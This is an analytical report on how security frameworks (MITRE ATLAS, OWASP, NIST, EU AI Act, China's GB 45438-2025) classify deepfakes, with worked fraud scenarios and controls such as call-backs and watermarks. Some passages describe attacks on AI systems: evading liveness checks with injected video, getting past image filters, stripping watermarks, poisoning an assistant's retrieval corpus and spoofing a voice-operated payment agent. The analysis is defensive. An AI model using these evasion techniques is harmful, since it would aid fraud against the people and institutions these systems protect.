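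Suppose a finance department receives 1,000 video calls about payments in a year, 10 of them fake. At the accuracy found in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, staff would recognise about 7 of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 208 of the 990 genuine callers. They couldn't refuse to pay every caller they suspected, and even if they did, they would still miss about three of the fakes.

A call-back rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on suspicion. If staff ring the person the caller claims to be, on a number from the company's records, before every large transfer, they also stop the fakes that nobody noticed. The rule can still fail if the employee takes the number from the fraudster's message, if the fraudster controls the director's real phone, or if staff are afraid to hang up on a director.

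Dual approval requires a second person to authorise a payment. If a fake fools each person 28% of the time and they judge it independently, it fools both only about 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28). But two people on the same call see the same convincing faces, so their judgements aren't independent. The second approver therefore needs to check the request outside the call.

Neither procedure fully protects against false job applicants. An employer has no trusted phone number for a stranger and has to verify the applicant's identity another way. If software does this remotely, the deepfake becomes an attack on a biometric system.

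The detection studies tested what people perceive, not whether employees follow payment rules, so they don't measure how many frauds call-backs prevent. But they do suggest that training should spend less time on odd blinking or robotic voices and more on the call-back rule. According to PromptRiskDB's *Deepfake-Assisted Phishing*, which reproduces ATLAS data, MITRE's "User Training" countermeasure covers both recognising synthetic media and checking sensitive requests through an independent channel, such as a known call-back number.

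### Deepfakes in ATT&CK and OWASP's guidance

In March 2026, MITRE added "Generate Content: Audio-Visual Content" to ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional intrusions. ATT&CK records what attackers do, whether the victim is a person or a machine, and some attackers now make false recordings before they contact a victim.

The technique doesn't require AI either. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) also covers material that attackers edit by hand or buy from someone else. Its examples include a group that made deepfake videos, another that used fake photographs on social media, and a third that put its own branded graphic on victims' desktops. Counting every use of the technique as a deepfake would therefore give the wrong total.

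MITRE warns that preventive controls can't easily stop the technique, because attackers prepare the material outside the victim's network. It suggests that defenders look for later stages of the attack, such as an attempt to gain access.

In October 2024, OWASP's generative AI project released the *Guide for Preparing and Responding to Deepfake Events*. The project had begun with the vulnerabilities of language models, then widened its audience earlier that year to include compliance officers and chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organisation's security (OWASP, 2024). The guide came out of the project's work on threat intelligence, which tracks how attackers use AI.

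These readers have to respond when a deepfake deceives an employee, even if every AI system in the company is working properly. A guide based on their duties can therefore include the Arup fraud. OWASP's two top-ten lists rank the risks of language-model applications and agents, and neither has an entry for deepfakes. The guide and the lists are compatible because they have different purposes and readers.

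### A human victim in a catalogue of attacks on AI

ATLAS is harder to explain. Its full name is "Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems", but in April 2026 MITRE added a technique called Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), in which attackers impersonate trusted people to obtain passwords, money or access to systems. MITRE describes these attacks as exploiting "human trust". Its examples include the Arup fraud and a romance scam in which the scammer impersonated the American actor Jason Momoa.

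These examples fit poorly with the rest of the catalogue. MITRE defines the ATLAS tactic of Initial Access as trying to get into an AI system, and Impact as trying to manipulate, disrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or to erode confidence in them. The criminals who called Arup wanted a bank transfer and were not attacking an AI system.

MITRE gives no reason in the entry for including a technique whose victim is human, and Cunningham and Dotter don't mention it in their article on the April updates, so any explanation is an inference. They describe ATLAS in that article as covering attacks "targeting AI-enabled systems".

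Deepfake phishing might belong in ATLAS because it can be a step towards attacking an AI system. A fraudster might use a cloned voice to get a password from an engineer who maintains a model, and then poison the model. ATLAS already includes other conventional steps of this kind, and its entry on impersonation mentions model repositories as targets. This would justify including deepfake phishing, but not using the romance scam as an example of it.

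Another possibility is that MITRE also includes attacks because the attacker uses AI. Since October 2023, ATLAS has had an entry for language models that chat with people to extract private information, which also has a human victim. On this reading, the 2026 entry continued an existing practice. MITRE had another place to put payment fraud, because it had launched a separate catalogue of financial fraud less than two weeks before it created the entry (MITRE, 2026).

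MITRE's labels can help readers separate attacks on models from other techniques. MITRE labels most techniques against models as applying to predictive, generative or agentic AI, but it labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing "Enterprise", as it does many conventional techniques. The entry does not prove that MITRE considers the Arup fraud an attack on an AI system.

The maturity label is more confusing. MITRE rates the technique "Feasible", its lowest level, meaning it has worked in research, even though the entry cites frauds that cost companies millions. MITRE reserves its highest level, "Realized", for techniques used in a real incident that targeted an AI-enabled system. The Arup fraud wouldn't qualify, which may explain the rating. But MITRE rates ordinary phishing and impersonation as "Realized", and PromptRiskDB shows no case studies linked to the deepfake entry, so the rating may only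 reflect a missing link to a case study. Either way, a company that filters ATLAS for attacks criminals have already used will miss this one.

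## Frameworks that treat synthetic media as a content or fraud problem

NIST's taxonomy of attacks has no category for the Arup fraud, but NIST covers synthetic media in other documents. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists twelve risks of generative AI. Prompt injection and data poisoning come under "information security". Deepfakes that mislead the public come under "information integrity". One example is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. Fake nudes come under a third risk, with other obscene and abusive content.

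Many rules and classifications outside NIST also deal with synthetic media without calling it an attack on AI. Some regulate how the content is labeled, others regulate the conduct of the people who make or spread it, and a few classify the campaigns that use it.

### How provenance marks work

A label is useful only if it stays with the content and somebody can check it. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* describes two main ways to record where content came from (its provenance).

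The first is metadata, descriptive information stored with the file, such as the date and the camera or AI tool that produced it. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has published a specification for signing it. The camera or software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the picture and its metadata, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient's software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a pixel or the date, the check fails. A certificate links the key to its owner.

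A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the metadata is true. If someone points a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph it took. NIST also warns that a genuine picture can mislead when shown out of context, and that technical proof of its origin may then create a false sense of trust.

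Social networks often strip metadata from uploaded files. A watermark is more durable because it is part of the content. One method for watermarking text uses a hidden rule to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before the model chooses each word. The model favours green words, and a detector uses the same rule to count them.

Suppose the two lists are always the same size. In 200 words by a human writer, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of

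√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1.

A text with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 20-word text, the same proportion would be 14 green words, and about 6% of human texts would have at least that many. Short texts are therefore hard to mark reliably. Texts with only one sensible wording, such as the answer to an arithmetic problem, are also hard to mark reliably.

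Many text watermarks record only that a particular system produced the text. If each developer keeps its watermark detector private, users have to check text with a separate service for each developer, but a public detector lets attackers test altered text against it. People who run a model on their own computers can usually turn off the watermark by editing the surrounding software.

| Mark | What it can show | What it can't show |
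|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metadata | What the last person to edit it wrote | Whether that is true |
| Signed metadata | Who vouched for the file, and that it hasn't changed since | Whether the signer was right, or the context honest |
| Watermark | That a particular system probably made the content | Whether the content is true or harmful |
| No mark | Very little | That the content is real |

The last row matters most to someone looking at an unfamiliar video. Suppose 200 of 1,000 videos are AI-made, 150 of those received a mark, and 50 of the marks disappeared when people shared the files. Of the 900 videos without a mark, 100 are still AI-made. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a video is real, since it lowers the chance that the video is synthetic from 20% to 11%.

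### Regulating the label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marks and labels. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 and gave older systems four more months to comply with the marking duty.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | A machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
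| Article 50(4) | Deployers, who use such systems | Disclosure of deepfakes, and of some AI-made text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and content published before the rules applied does not have to be labelled. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the final guidance excludes source code, translations and short outputs from the marking duty. The Commission may have excluded code and short texts because they are among the hardest content to watermark.

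The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply. According to the code, six independent experts led the drafting, and it was published on 10 June 2026. One section covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers labelling by deployers, including an optional EU icon and lighter treatment for art and satire.

By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, the maker of Grok.

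It is less clear how much legal protection signatories get. The Commission describes the code as a "legally certain pathway" to guaranteeing and demonstrating compliance, but according to the preamble to the July regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of conformity. The Commission intends to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, so their supervision will probably be simpler, but they could still be in breach of the act.

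Article 50 would do little for the finance clerk. The fraudster does not intend to disclose the deepfake and can choose a tool that adds no mark. Even if the tool added one, the calling software might not check for it. The duty works better on companies and publishers with a reputation to protect. Article 50 is meant to let people know what they are looking at, whereas Article 15 protects high-risk AI systems from attackers.

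### Regulating conduct

Other laws focus on what people do with the content. For example, the criminals who called Arup would still have committed fraud if they had used skilled impersonators instead of synthetic faces.

The Take It Down Act, a US law from May 2025, applies the same approach to intimate images. Under the act, knowingly publishing such an image of an identifiable person without consent is a federal crime, subject to further conditions. The act covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries". A forgery must be indistinguishable from a real picture to a reasonable person, but it need not be made with AI. Threatening to publish can also be a crime.

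The act treats all four versions of the colleague's fake nude alike, because the offence doesn't depend on whether the maker defeated a filter. It covers publishing the picture or using it as a threat, so a maker who only keeps the picture on their phone doesn't commit the offence.

The act also gave online platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. They must take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Comparing image hashes can help platforms find these copies. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops the picture, but a "perceptual" hash stays similar, so it can also find edited copies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the short deadline because platforms might delete lawful material to be safe.

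The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images applies earlier, when a company releases a tool. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider hasn't adequately guarded against. The second condition covers only results that users can get without "significant technical modification".

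| How someone makes the colleague's picture | Misuse enablement under NIST's taxonomy? | Has the provider broken the EU ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past a filter on a hosted image service | Yes | Only if the safeguards were inadequate or the provider failed to correct known misuse |
| Asks a hosted service that has no filter | No | Yes, if it has no other adequate safeguard |
| Removes the safeguards from a downloaded model | Yes | Probably not, if this takes significant technical modification |
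| Uses a tool built to undress people | No | Yes |

The last two columns are almost opposites because the EU ban mainly applies when the provider had no adequate safeguard for a user to defeat. The first row is the hardest to decide because, under the preamble, providers should anticipate foreseeable ways around their filters. If a user could get past a service's filter by misspelling a name, the service might have broken the ban even though the user was also an attacker.

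The ban also applies to deployers who use any AI system to make such images. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The person who made the colleague's picture may therefore not be covered by the ban, only by national criminal law.

### Classifying the campaign

Analysts of influence operations study the whole effort to change what an audience believes. Many use DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management), an open framework that borrows its structure of tactics and techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK but covers operations that target audiences rather than computer networks. DISARM also has a companion list of countermeasures. The EU's diplomatic service uses the framework in its reports on foreign information manipulation.

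Suppose the fraudster who cloned the finance director's face now wants to profit from a fall in the company's share price.

| Step | DISARM tactic |
|---|---|
| Decides to frighten shareholders into selling | Plan Objectives |
| Studies where small investors get their news | Target Audience Analysis |
| Invents a story that the company is hiding losses | Develop Narratives |
| Makes a video of the director admitting it | Develop Content |
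| Opens accounts that pose as worried investors | Establish Assets |
| Posts the video and gets the accounts to repost it | Deliver Content; Maximise Exposure |
| Watches the share price | Assess Effectiveness |

The deepfake takes up one row, and a forged letter could replace it without changing the other rows. An analyst could catch either version by noticing that fifty new accounts had posted the same story, but would miss the letter by looking only for synthetic video. Stopping the accounts may also do more good than removing one copy of the video.

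This approach is less useful when there is no campaign. DISARM helps little with analyzing the Arup call, whose audience was one employee, or a single fake posted as a joke. Analysts also need evidence that the accounts were working together, which outsiders often struggle to get.

### A cybersecurity standard for labels

China's rules on synthetic content look much like Article 50, but the accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, is titled "Cybersecurity Technology". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* provides an English translation. The standard took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the government measures it supports.

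It requires visible or audible labels that identify content as AI-made. On a picture, the text's height must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. On a video, the label must appear from the opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

The file's metadata must also contain a hidden label with the provider's name, a reference number and a value of 1, 2 or 3, meaning that the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-made. The standard permits watermarks but doesn't require them. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, says this is because many smaller platforms lack the technical ability to use them. The system relies instead on platforms to check and update the metadata. To save costs,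 the label keeps details of only the latest platform to distribute the file, so it can't be used to trace the file's whole route.

Yu reports that major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items within about four months, and that major platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. In a survey by the secretariat of the cybersecurity standards committee, 60% of respondents found the labels effective as warnings. Yu also believes the labelling system has reduced the spread of false information. The figures don't establish this, because they don't measure how much deception the labels prevented.

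The word "cybersecurity" partly reflects who wrote the rules. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) names the national cybersecurity committee, TC260, as one of the two bodies that finalised the standard. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a translation of the measures, cites the Cybersecurity Law as a legal basis. Placing labelling under cybersecurity therefore gives it an existing regulator and legal foundation.

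It also reflects a broader idea of security. Yu includes disinformation and deepfake fraud among "security risks" and connects them to social stability. Another draft in the "Cybersecurity Technology" series covers the data used to train generative AI. A note in CSET's translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, explains that the draft's concept of security includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and preventing disinformation, as well as physical safety.

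GB 45438-2025 does not treat a deepfake as an attack on an AI system. It contains no defences against poisoning, evasion or prompt injection, so a company could comply fully while running a model that anyone could manipulate. A properly labelled deepfake satisfies the standard even though it imitates a real person. China's standard and ETSI's baseline standard regulate different things, although both concern AI and cybersecurity.

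Security in the narrower sense appears only in the protection of labels, where the label is the asset and anyone who forges or removes it is the attacker. The metadata format reserves a field that providers can use to protect the integrity of the content and its label. Yu also wants the authorities to act against people who supply tools for undermining labels.

### A map that holds both subjects

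The MIT AI Risk Repository covers both attacks on AI systems and harm that people do with synthetic media. Its researchers searched the academic literature, consulted experts and followed up references to find existing classifications of AI risk. They then copied out each risk and sorted it.

The repository contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks when it opened in August 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* describes a later update that raised the total to 1,612 entries from 65 documents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now gives more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. Several frameworks may describe the same danger, and each description gets its own entry, so there are fewer distinct dangers than entries. A subject with many entries is one that frameworks mention often, which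 doesn't make it likely or severe.

The repository sorts the entries in two ways. Its domain taxonomy has 7 domains and 24 subdomains, and separates the subjects as follows.

| Subject | Domain | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Privacy and security | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| False statements that a model makes by mistake | Misinformation | False or misleading information |
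| Disinformation campaigns | Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
| Impersonation for money; sexual images made to humiliate | Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |

The causal taxonomy instead records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. It classifies a spammer who evades a filter and a fraudster who uses a cloned face on a call to a clerk the same way, because both are people acting intentionally after deployment. Only the domain taxonomy shows that the spammer exploited a weakness in an AI system, while the fraudster used an AI system as a tool.

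The use of a cloned face to open a bank account fits two subdomains, because the fraudster impersonated someone for money and also fooled an AI system. The repository doesn't rank one above the other. Its researchers classify risks as the original documents describe them, so the same case could be classified as fraud if it came from a bank's fraud department and as an attack on an AI system if it came from a paper on face recognition.

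## The arguments for placing deepfakes inside or outside AI security

The MIT researchers could classify the same cloned face as both fraud and an attack on AI. People who write security guidance usually have to choose, because each threat they include needs controls and readers who can apply them. There is little disagreement about the bank's identity check, where a deepfake deceived an AI system. The dispute is mainly about deepfakes that deceive only people, such as the cloned face on the video call to the finance clerk.

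### The case for exclusion

The argument for leaving these deepfakes out of AI security has four premises:

1. AI security protects AI assets.
2. A deepfake shown only to a person harms no AI asset.
3. The controls against it are identity checks, payment procedures and content rules.
4. A threat belongs in the guidance that explains its controls.

If all four premises are true, such deepfakes belong in guidance on fraud, identity or content. The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, but some of its premises have supporters.

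The OWASP AI Exchange comes closest to defining AI security as the protection of AI assets. It covers only threats to those assets and places the use of an AI system to attack others "outside the scope", treating this as a matter of responsible use.

One objection is that security covers more than computers. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Sessions* (2025) quotes the list of assets in the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, which includes people and services as well as data and software. The Cyber AI Profile applies that framework to AI, so it helps to protect the clerk too. A supporter of exclusion can reply that this makes the clerk a concern of cybersecurity but not of AI security, since companies that use no AI also have clerks.

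The AI Exchange covers only threats to AI-specific assets, but it says AI security also includes threats to other assets, which it leaves to other publications. By "other assets" it means things like an AI system's user database, so this description doesn't include the Arup fraud. But the AI Exchange's approach does show that a publisher can limit a guide to AI assets without claiming that AI security includes nothing else.

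The premise that a deepfake shown to a person harms no AI asset fits the scope of OWASP's AI Exchange, though OWASP doesn't state it. However, Megas and colleagues warn that deepfake attacks on staff could introduce malware, which might then reach a model or its training data. In that case, the malware damages the model, and a classification can record the attack at that step. If the deepfake also counted as an attack on AI because it led to one, so would bribing an engineer or stealing an office key. The premise holds for the deepfake itself, but an investigator who looks no further could miss an attack on a model.

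The premise about controls is well supported. OWASP's *Guide for Preparing and Responding to Deepfake Events* advises security staff to make sure people follow procedures, maintain financial controls and plan for incidents. It says they don't need new detection technology or intensive training in spotting fakes. Announcing the guide, OWASP (2024) explains that detection is still maturing, whereas strong authentication will remain useful as deepfakes improve. Megas and colleagues similarly write that the way to mitigate AI-enabled attacks on identities and credentials "remains the same". The content rules in the premise come from laws such as the AI Act, not from these guides.

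Megas and colleagues also provide evidence against the premise. They want updated training and automated defences against AI-enabled phishing, including fake audio and video. Under Thwart, their heading for attacks made with AI, they give staff awareness the highest priority. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, participants in the agency's working sessions thought that knowing whether an attack is AI-enabled helps in deciding how to respond.

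OWASP's advice is compatible with these points, since updated training can still teach staff to follow an old procedure. But telling people to use the old controls may not be enough. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft profile, and a recurring request was to explain what "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" meant.

The premise that a threat belongs in the same field as its controls is also a reconstruction, and it is the weakest of the four. The AI Exchange includes encrypting a training database, which is an ordinary control. Megas and colleagues write that organisations can protect training data with the same encryption and backups they use for other software. If having ordinary controls were enough to exclude a threat, training data theft would also fall outside AI security. The case for exclusion therefore depends on which assets AI security protects. The controls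 are more useful for deciding which publication should contain the detailed instructions.

### The case for inclusion

The argument for including deepfakes that deceive people also has four premises, each of which is a separate reason:

1. Attackers combine steps and use the same fakes against people and machines.
2. The same security team has to respond.
3. The developers of generative models hold some of the controls.
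4. If AI security guidance omits deepfakes, nobody is responsible for them.

The premise about combined steps matches MITRE's description of deepfakes in ATLAS as a means of phishing people or evading biometric identity checks. According to MITRE, a few seconds of public audio, such as from an earnings call, can be enough to clone a voice. An attacker could use the same cloned voice to deceive an employee and to pass a bank's automated voice check. Megas and colleagues add that knowing how attackers use AI helps organisations secure their own AI systems.

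However, two attacks aren't the same kind of attack just because they use the same tool. Fraudsters use telephones against both clerks and automated banking services, but a fraudulent call to a clerk isn't an attack on the banking service. This is a reason not to put both uses of a deepfake in one category of a taxonomy. It is a weaker reason to leave the making of a deepfake out of a catalogue of attackers' steps, because the omission would hide the connection between the two uses.

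The idea that one team must respond is partly an inference from two statements, neither of which requires a single team to do all the work. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), a cybersecurity information sheet from the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA, advised organisations to share information about deepfakes, rehearse their responses and train staff. When NIST announced the draft profile, its co-author Barbara Cuthill said that "every organization will have to deal with all three" of its areas, including attacks made with AI.

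Megas and colleagues expect AI-enabled attacks to affect security teams, software teams and outside suppliers, and recommend keeping all of them informed. The law firm Baker Donelson (2025) wants legal, public relations, IT and security staff to know their roles before a deepfake appears. In a large company, the person who approves payments may never meet the person who retrains a model. NIST also heard that cybersecurity and AI specialists have little training in common and use different terms.

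A small company may have one person responsible for all its security, and a handbook for that person should cover both kinds of deepfake. This is a reason to organise some guidance by the reader's job, but it doesn't make the call to the clerk an attack on an AI system.

Developers of generative models can apply some of the controls against deepfakes, and ETSI advises them to restrict what their models can produce. A determined fraudster can choose another tool, and MITRE notes that attackers may use open-source software designed for legitimate purposes, but restrictions can still stop people who won't go to that trouble. Because these restrictions work when someone makes the fake, they are a reason for AI security guidance to cover image and voice generators, but not to cover a finance department's payment rules.

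People who advise companies often worry that nobody will be responsible. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, says the challenge is no longer awareness but "ownership", according to Biometric Update. Baker Donelson warns that a company's response could be fragmented and slow without a coordinated plan. NIST's slides also mention "unclear ownership" of AI risk, but in a summary of discussions about securing AI systems. None of these sources attributes the problem to the scope of AI security guidance, so that part of the premise is a reconstruction.

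There is some evidence that existing AI guidance did little to prepare employees for fake calls. Before drafting its profile, NIST compared the measures recommended in that guidance with the categories in its Cybersecurity Framework. The guidance came from publishers including Google, MITRE, OWASP and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NIST scored each category from 0 to 1 by how much the guidance emphasized it. Data security scored 0.96, but staff awareness and training scored only 0.08. NIST meant these scores only as an aid to discussion.

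Still, a company can make someone responsible for checking large transfers without reading anything about AI. Guidance on fraud may already cover the threat well, and Reality Defender has a commercial interest in persuading companies to prepare for deepfakes. The premise does support a cross-reference, so that a reader who looks for deepfakes in a guide to AI security and doesn't find them at least learns where else to look.

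### Too broad or too narrow

Including more threats makes a guide harder for security teams to use. Heads of security told NIST that their "hands are already full" and that they would benefit from help setting priorities. A guide to every crime people commit with AI would have to cover romance scams, blackmail and fake product reviews. A security team can do little about most of these, and the controls it could use would be harder to find.

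The Cyber AI Profile shows how quickly guidance can grow even when it is limited to cybersecurity. Megas and colleagues consider 106 outcomes under each of three areas, or 318 combinations. For many of the outcomes under Thwart, one of the three areas, they say only that standard practices apply. Readers short of time can start with the outcomes marked as most urgent, but commenters asked NIST to reconsider the priorities and clarify how the three areas relate. In November, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

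Limiting AI security to attacks on AI systems can miss the most common losses. Investment fraud, which deceived investors rather than AI systems, accounted for most of the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints. A guide to poisoning and evasion would be little help in reducing those losses. The figures can't show whether attacks on AI systems cost less, because a company may not notice or report that someone has poisoned its model.

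Suppose a company expects a fake video call to cost it $20 million once every 20 years, and a manipulated AI assistant to cost it $200,000 once every two years. Its expected losses per year are

$20,000,000 ÷ 20 + $200,000 ÷ 2 = $1,000,000 + $100,000 = $1,100,000.

A manager who planned only for attacks on AI systems would address about 9% of that total. A guide limited to those attacks could still be correct and complete on its own subject, but the manager would be wrong to treat it as a list of every danger that AI poses to the company. The size of a loss is a good reason to spend money on preventing it, but not to classify it as an attack on AI.

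### How the main frameworks decide

Much of the apparent disagreement between frameworks comes from their different criteria. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), for example, covers a deepfake only if a model is under attack.

| Framework | Place of deepfakes | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Evasion, if they deceive a model; no category for those that deceive only people | The attack exploits machine learning |
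| Draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues | Under Thwart, including those aimed at staff | The attacker uses AI |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Evasion, if they mislead a model; otherwise out of scope | The threat is to an AI asset |
| OWASP's deepfake guide | The whole subject | Security staff have to respond |
| OWASP's two Top 10 lists | No entry | Severity for language-model applications and agents |
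| MITRE's ATLAS | Separate techniques for making a deepfake, evading a model and phishing a person | The attacker's steps |
| ETSI's baseline standard | Not named, but a system must withstand hostile inputs | Developers and operators can apply the control |
| ETSI's report on generative AI | One of seven harms | Generative AI causes or worsens the harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Content that its users must disclose | The content would appear authentic to a person |
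| MIT AI Risk Repository | Fraud, disinformation or an attack on AI | The original author's description of the risk |

OWASP can exclude the deepfake call to the clerk from the AI Exchange and still include it in the deepfake guide, because the Exchange is about protecting AI systems and the guide is for people who respond to incidents. Two frameworks disagree only if they classify the same case differently under the same criterion. ATLAS comes closest to such a disagreement, because MITRE presents it as a catalogue of threats to AI systems even though it includes phishing of people.

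### Three questions for placing an event

A publisher can also take a middle position, classifying each event by its target and who can apply a control, and referring readers elsewhere for events it doesn't cover. OWASP's separate publications come close to this, though the general rule is this report's inference.

The rule has drawbacks. An event may have several targets, so anyone counting incidents has to avoid counting a case with two entries twice. Cross-references can also go out of date. Megas and colleagues cite OWASP's "LLM03 Supply Chain", which was correct in December 2025, but LLM03 has meant excessive agency since OWASP reordered its list in August 2026. Readers can still find the right entry because the citation includes its name as well as its number.

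Three questions turn this position into a procedure:

- **Did the event deceive or damage an AI system?** If so, it belongs with attacks such as evasion and poisoning.
- **Did someone defeat a safeguard on a generative model?** If so, it also belongs under misuse, as Vassilev uses the term.
- **Who can act?** The answer determines who needs guidance, and often includes several groups.

If the answer to either the question about deception or the one about safeguards is yes, the event falls within AI security, although a taxonomy such as NIST's also requires an adversary. The question about who can act applies whatever the other answers are, so there is still something to discuss when both are no.

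The answer to the question about safeguards is usually unknown at first, because a finished fake rarely shows how it was made. The table applies the other two questions to the identity check, the video call and two new cases.

| Event | Did it deceive or damage an AI system? | Who can act? | Main place, and cross-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned face in a bank's identity check | Yes, the liveness check | The bank and its software supplier | Attacks on AI; identity fraud |
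| Cloned face on a call to a clerk | No | The company that employs the clerk | Payment fraud; AI-enabled attacks |
| Cloned voice giving orders to an agent | Yes, if the agent checks voices | The agent's developer and operator | Security of agents; payment procedures |
| Fake news video that an assistant repeats as fact | Yes, though perhaps by accident | The assistant's operator, the video platform and the company in the video | Security or accuracy of AI systems; disinformation |

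In the identity check, the bank can require its supplier to test the software against injected video, the method iProov's team used to get a swapped face past a financial app. In the video call, there is no AI system to repair, so the company's best response is to change its payment procedure. If investigators later found that the fraudster had bypassed a filter to make the face, the filter's owner would also have an attack to deal with, but the company would still need the new procedure.

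### A cloned voice giving orders to an agent

Suppose the company replaces the clerk with a voice-operated agent that can make payments. The fraudster phones the agent and orders the same transfer in the finance director's cloned voice.

The classification depends on how the agent decides whom to obey. If it uses a model to check that the voice is genuine, and the model accepts the clone, the attack is evasion. If the agent obeys anyone who calls, the fault is a lack of access control, and the cloning makes no difference because the fraudster could have used their own voice.

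The order could also count as prompt injection, since the agent follows an instruction against its operator's wishes. But this label could lead engineers to the wrong defence. The fraudster might fake only the director's identity and use exactly the words the director would use, so a filter for suspicious instructions would not flag the order.

The AI Exchange recommends enforcing access control in the software around a model instead of relying on the model's instructions. For example, the agent could prepare the payment, and the payment system could release it only after the director confirmed it on a registered phone. This closely resembles the call-back rule that would have protected the clerk. Replacing the clerk with an agent brings the fraud into AI security, but the best control hardly changes. A classification based on targets therefore separates two frauds that a classification based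 on controls would group together.

### A fake news video repeated by an assistant

Now suppose the fraudster posts a fake video in which the director admits that the company is hiding losses. An investor asks an AI assistant for news about the company. The assistant finds the video and reports the hidden losses as fact.

If the fraudster planted the video to make assistants repeat it, this fits what the AI Exchange calls data poisoning of the retrieval corpus, the material an assistant searches. If the fraudster meant it only for human viewers, the assistant made an unplanned mistake, and the AI Exchange considers correctness in the absence of an attack a matter for data and model engineers, not security. The investor reads the same false statement either way, and the assistant's operator may never learn what the fraudster intended.

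If the investor had asked what the director says in the video, the assistant could have accurately answered that the director admits to hidden losses. It went wrong by presenting the contents of the video as a fact about the company.

The operator can reduce this problem without knowing the fraudster's motive. The AI Exchange suggests checking whether answers cite their sources in a way that someone can verify. If the assistant named the video as its only source, the investor would have a reason to be cautious. The video platform could label or remove the fake, and the company could publish a denial.

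The machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires may also be more useful here than on the call to the clerk, who has no practical way to check for them while talking. An operator can program an assistant to look for a mark in every video it retrieves, although an unmarked video may still be fake.
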